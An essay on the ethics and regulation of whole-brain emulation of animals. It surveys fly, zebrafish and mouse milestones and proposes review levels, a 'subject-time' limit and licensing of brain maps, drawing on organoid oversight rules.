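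Despite this, the model works surprisingly well. When Shiu's team switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neuron that extends a fly's feeding tube. The team compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91% were correct. This figure comes from a 2025 report that Shiu co-wrote, but the experiments used real flies, so it is good evidence that the wiring explains a lot about these circuits. It is much weaker evidence of a working fly mind, because the model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, unlike those in a living brain.

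In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from Shiu's published work. The new part was the link between brain and body, which Eon hadn't released at the time.

Then in September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*. Three days later, *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (新智元, 2026) reported that a master's student had taken two days to get a fly brain flying in Minecraft using GPT-6.

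Zebrafish milestones need to specify the animal's age, because a larva a few days old has about 100,000 neurons and an adult has about 10 million. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, counts zebrafish among the animals with complete brain maps, but *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* describes the larval map as still being built. The second description seems safer, since Zanichelli and colleagues expected corrections to the map to take a few years.

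For the mouse, the biggest recent advance is a simulation of the whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The model represents each neuron as a branching tree and tracks the electrical signals along it. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), a partner in the project, writes that it simulates "both form and function", but the published run shows a cortex at rest, without sensory input or a task to perform. The team built the model from databases of typical cells and connections, so it doesn't copy any particular mouse.

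Nobody can yet copy a particular mouse's brain. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping the whole brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to correct the computer's tracing. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100 million, because of swellable tissue, coloured protein labels and better software. Eon says it will emulate a mouse within two years. It is hard to see how it could do so unless it uses a much less complete map or has a method that others don't.

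The human row mostly concerns computing. Researchers have run networks of 86 billion simplified neurons, which shows that computers can handle networks of that size. But the original release for the largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution included only 104 fully corrected cells. The Asimov Press author, who also worked on the 2025 report, thinks a human emulation is likely in the next few decades.

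### When has a laboratory reached a milestone?

The field has no standard test for an adequate emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues scored models on ten dimensions, and no model did well on all ten. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons, while the web version, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), sets the figure at 95%. If a regulator adopted either threshold, a laboratory could avoid review by leaving out enough unneeded neurons to fall below it.

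Realistic behaviour would be a worse test. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training, and Tuthill and colleagues call their creation "biologically meaningless". The journal's reviewers wanted more analysis but judged the evidence for the basic point solid. This doesn't show that Eon's fly works the same way, but a video of Eon's fly can't rule that out.

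It seems better to set the level of review by what a team is trying to copy. A company that scans a mouse's brain in order to run it should follow the rules for mice, even if its first version can only twitch. This also lets the committee act before the emulation first runs.

### Which parts of the existing approach transfer?

The requirement to justify a complex model over a simpler one applies unchanged to brain emulation, and it may be the most useful part of the ISSCR's rules. A team that wants to know which neurons make a fly feed doesn't need an emulated fly that can learn or walk, because Shiu already answered much of that question with crude simulated neurons. The requirement is easier to enforce in software because the team can delete half the model and check whether the result changes, which takes less work than growing a second kind of organoid.

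Reporting also carries over from organoid oversight unchanged. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so one register of projects could cover nearly all of them at very little cost. Setting one up would be much harder after the field has grown.

An exemption from review makes sense for small circuits and generic simulations, but it needs an end condition, which the ISSCR's exemption for neural organoids lacks. The Fugaku cortex could stay exempt while it runs alone at rest. It should lose the exemption if someone connects it to a brainstem and a body, since the argument for exempting it is that it has neither.

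Specialised review of emulations would need different experts from organoid review. The committee would want a computational neuroscientist, someone who studies pain in the species concerned and an engineer who can read the records of each run. The lay members and ethicists could stay the same.

Staged approval would also work for emulations, but the committee would have to invent the stages, because an emulation copied from an adult doesn't develop. It would approve separate regions first, then the whole brain, then a body, and only then anything painful. But a laboratory can stop an emulation mid-run, save it and let the committee examine it for a month, which is impossible with living tissue.

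A provisional ban like the ISSCR's category 3A would suit the most worrying milestones, but an emulation ban should specify who can lift it and what evidence they would need. Otherwise it could become permanent through neglect, or disappear as soon as a powerful company found it inconvenient.

Committees should revisit the rules whenever a team starts to map the whole brain of a new kind of animal, rather than at fixed intervals. The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain fell from billions of dollars to about $100 million within a few years, so a committee that met every five years could miss the whole change. Waiting for the finished map would be too late, judging by how quickly the fly's brain map was put to use in Minecraft.

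### Why a 14-day limit fails

A time limit is the one part that fails as it stands. Two weeks in a dish is two weeks for an embryo, but an emulation can run faster or slower than the original animal, and a laboratory can run many copies at once. The relevant quantity is subject-time, the total time that passes for all the copies:

subject-days = number of copies × speed relative to the animal × calendar days

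Suppose a laboratory runs 50 copies of a mouse emulation at 20 times normal speed for 14 days. That makes 50 × 20 × 14 = 14,000 subject-days, or about 38 years. Laboratory mice typically live for two or three years, so the laboratory would emulate about 15 mouse lifetimes without breaking a rule that limits runs to 14 calendar days. If the rule instead allowed only 14 subject-days in total, the laboratory would reach the limit in about 20 minutes.

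A calendar limit can also be far too strict. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that the Fugaku cortex took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At that speed, 14 days of computing would cover only 10.5 hours of a mouse's life. Emulations this detailed are therefore some way from running 20 times faster than a mouse, but a rule for emulation should still work when they do.

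A limit on total subject-time could still allow a single copy to spend years alone in a simulated box. A limit on the length of each run would prevent that, but a laboratory could run a copy for a day, reset it to the saved starting point and repeat this thousands of times, accumulating an enormous total. A regulator would need to limit both the total and the longest run.

Subject-time doesn't measure suffering. An hour of severe pain is worse than a month of dozing, so the laboratory should count time under painful conditions separately. It is also debatable whether 50 copies that receive identical inputs have 50 experiences or only one. Counting all 50 is the cautious choice, and it would rarely hinder research much, since researchers have little reason to run 50 copies of an experiment that will all give the same result.

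### An illustrative set of levels

The placements below are the author's illustration. No regulator has proposed them.

| Milestone | Review level | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated circuit or generic cortex | Exempt | No complete brain, senses or body | Ten million cortical neurons may be enough if the cortex produces sentience |
| Worm | Exempt | Weak evidence that worms feel anything | A register is easiest to start with the first milestone |
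| Adult fly | Reportable | Some chance that insects feel pain | A report does nothing for a fly that is suffering |
| Larval zebrafish | Specialised review | A vertebrate brainstem, and larvae learn to avoid electric shocks | It has fewer neurons than the fly |
| Mouse | Specialised review, staged approval and a limit on subject-time | The original can certainly suffer | Researchers might go back to live mice |
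| Monkey | Not permitted for now | Mouse emulations should reveal the problems first | It could spare live monkeys |
| Human | Not permitted for now | It might be a person whom nobody could rightly switch off | It overrides willing volunteers, and the work may move abroad |

The line between the fly and the zebrafish is the hardest to defend. Flies learn from bad experiences too, and some midbrain theories may also apply to insects. The line is there partly for practical reasons. The fly's map is free to download and hobbyists already run it, so a committee could not realistically approve each project. If the evidence for insect sentience became much stronger, the people who publish models could at least leave out the pain circuits.

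The objection about live mice is serious because in the United States an emulated mouse could easily end up with more protection than a real one, and a scientist in a hurry might choose the real one. A committee could reduce this problem by quickly approving projects that would replace experiments on living animals. It would still have to check that the replacement happened, because researchers may run the emulation and then repeat the work on mice.

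If people want a provisional ban on human emulation, they should agree on it before anyone emulates a mouse, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect that success with mice would trigger massive investment in human emulations.

### A mouse in a simulated body

Suppose a company wants to test new painkillers on a mouse emulation with a simulated body. It will scan one mouse, rebuild the wiring, estimate the missing values, and compare the emulation's behavior with and without each drug. This is a difficult case because the project has an obvious medical purpose and can't succeed without the pain circuits.

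The company would register the project before scanning the mouse. The committee would then have years to prepare, if mapping takes nearly as long as Asimov Press suggests. It would first ask why the company needs a whole mouse. For a drug that acts on the spinal cord, a model of the spinal cord and a few sensory neurons might be enough, and that model would be far less likely to feel anything. The company could reasonably answer that a painkiller has to stop pain from being unpleasant, and that a spinal cord model can't show whether it does.

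If the committee accepted this, the company would start by fitting separate brain regions to recordings from real mice. About 52 million of the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, and people can remain conscious without one. The company could therefore do much of the fitting before running a complete brain.

The first complete runs would last a few subject-minutes each, with one copy and no painful input. An outside engineer would check the records for faults, such as pain circuits that never switch off. If the engineer found one, the company would delete the run, correct the fault and begin again from the separate regions.

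Next the company would add the body, in harmless surroundings. The committee should ask for a control inspired by the digital sphinx, in which the company scrambles the mouse's wiring and retrains the link to the body. If the scrambled mouse walks just as well, the walking is no evidence that the company has copied a mouse. The company would have no justification for hurting the emulation at that point, because it could learn nothing about painkillers from the results.

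Only an emulation that passed would go on to painful tests. The committee would allow the mildest stimulus that could give an answer and a fixed amount of subject-time, perhaps ten hours across all copies. Fifty copies running at 20 times normal speed would use this up in 36 seconds, so the software would have to enforce the limit. The company would report the results before asking for more.

It is fair to criticize a slow committee for making patients wait for better painkillers to protect an emulated mouse that may feel nothing. That criticism is less convincing against the conditions themselves, since a careful company would meet most of them anyway to find out whether its emulation works.

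### Rival rules

Metzinger's moratorium, proposed in 2021, is much stricter. It would last until 2050 and would also cover research that directly aims at artificial consciousness. The subject-time calculation is probably the best argument for it. If a laboratory can fit 38 years of suffering into a fortnight, one careless group could do more harm than many animal laboratories, and a committee that occasionally makes mistakes may not be good enough.

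But the ban would also stop the work most likely to show whether the fear is justified, along with emulations that might replace animal experiments. And if a human emulation really is a few decades away, the ban would delay a mouse emulation and then expire at about the time people most wanted it in place. A ban with conditions for lifting it seems better than one with a fixed end date.

Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley's *Digital suffering* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view of emulation. They propose to create advanced digital minds only if we have some way of knowing what those minds experience, to monitor them, and to keep them out of states that indicate suffering. They think emulation suits this plan especially well, because an emulation's states correspond to those of a brain that scientists can study. If a pattern of activity accompanies pain in a mouse, a laboratory can watch for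 the same pattern in the emulation and stop the run if it appears.

Saad and Bradley's plan relies on an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, a switch swaps part of your brain for a chip that does exactly the same job. If the chip gave you different experiences, someone could flip the switch back and forth, and your experiences would change wildly without your noticing or mentioning it. This seems absurd, so Saad and Bradley infer that systems which work in the same way have the same experiences.

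People who think consciousness requires living tissue will reject this argument, but they also have less reason to worry about digital suffering. A bigger practical problem is that no existing model works the same way as a brain. The fly models leave out most chemical signals, and a mouse emulation with similar gaps might suffer in a pattern that no mouse shows. The monitoring is worth adopting, and the company in the mouse example would need it, but it isn't reliable enough to replace limits on what the company may do. Strictly applied, their plan would also forbid the painkiller tests, since those require the states it is meant to prevent.

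Birch's principle that regulation should run ahead of the technology is compatible with a set of review levels, because it mainly concerns when to write them. It is hard to know how far ahead regulators should be. If they believed every announcement, they would need rules for mice by 2028, and they might waste time on a project that never works. Progress in brain mapping is a better guide, because nobody can copy a whole mouse brain without first scanning one, which is slow, expensive and hard to do in secret.

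The remaining option is to have no special rule, and the case for it is stronger than its critics allow. Today's models are crude, no wiring map of a whole mouse brain exists, and software may never feel anything. Rules written now could also be wrong in ways that are hard to undo. These reasons are enough to justify having no special rule for worm emulations. For mouse emulations, they justify waiting to write the details, but not waiting to set up a register, which would be cheap and easy to abolish.

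### Who would review a private laboratory?

Private laboratories are likely to do much of this work, so a system of university committees would not cover much of it. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that startups and focused research organisations (non-profit teams built around one large project) may suit the next stage better than universities.

Funders and journals have limited power here. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a $150 million programme in 2023 to develop ways of mapping brain connections, and it could have made registration a condition of the grants. But one of the largest projects, a Harvard-led effort to map part of a mouse's brain, appears to be continuing without NIH money after a change in funding priorities. Eon announced its fly with a video and blog posts, so no journal editor had the chance to ask for proof of ethical approval first.

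Carboncopies has written an ethics framework that covers researchers' responsibilities over time and patients' informed consent. It is a useful start for human emulation, but informed consent doesn't protect mice. The framework is also voluntary, so it binds only people who already agree with it.

Regulators could try to monitor computers instead. That might detect a human emulation, but probably not a mouse emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with simple neurons needs one to two terabytes of memory, and a single top chip holds up to 288 gigabytes. Many companies own far more than the four to seven chips needed to store it, though the emulation might run slowly because the chips would have to exchange so many signals.

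The map is a much better place to intervene, because few groups can make one and everyone who wants to emulate a mouse brain needs one. The people who publish the first whole mouse map could require users to register any plan to run it as a complete brain. This would annoy scientists who believe in open data, with good reason, since open maps are why fly research has moved so quickly. But the condition could be narrow enough to leave most of them alone, so that someone who wants to trace a pathway or count synapses could download the map as usual.

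A data licence won't stop a company that makes its own map, and someone may leak a copy. For vertebrates, a national regulator with legal powers seems necessary eventually. Britain already licenses experiments on living animals, including those run by companies, so its inspectors would learn of a mouse project when the company applied to use the animal, and could then ask whether anyone intends to run the result. The United States has no equivalent for a private company that uses only mice and takes no federal money. Until Congress creates a duty to register, such a company could scan a mouse and start 50 copies without telling anyone.
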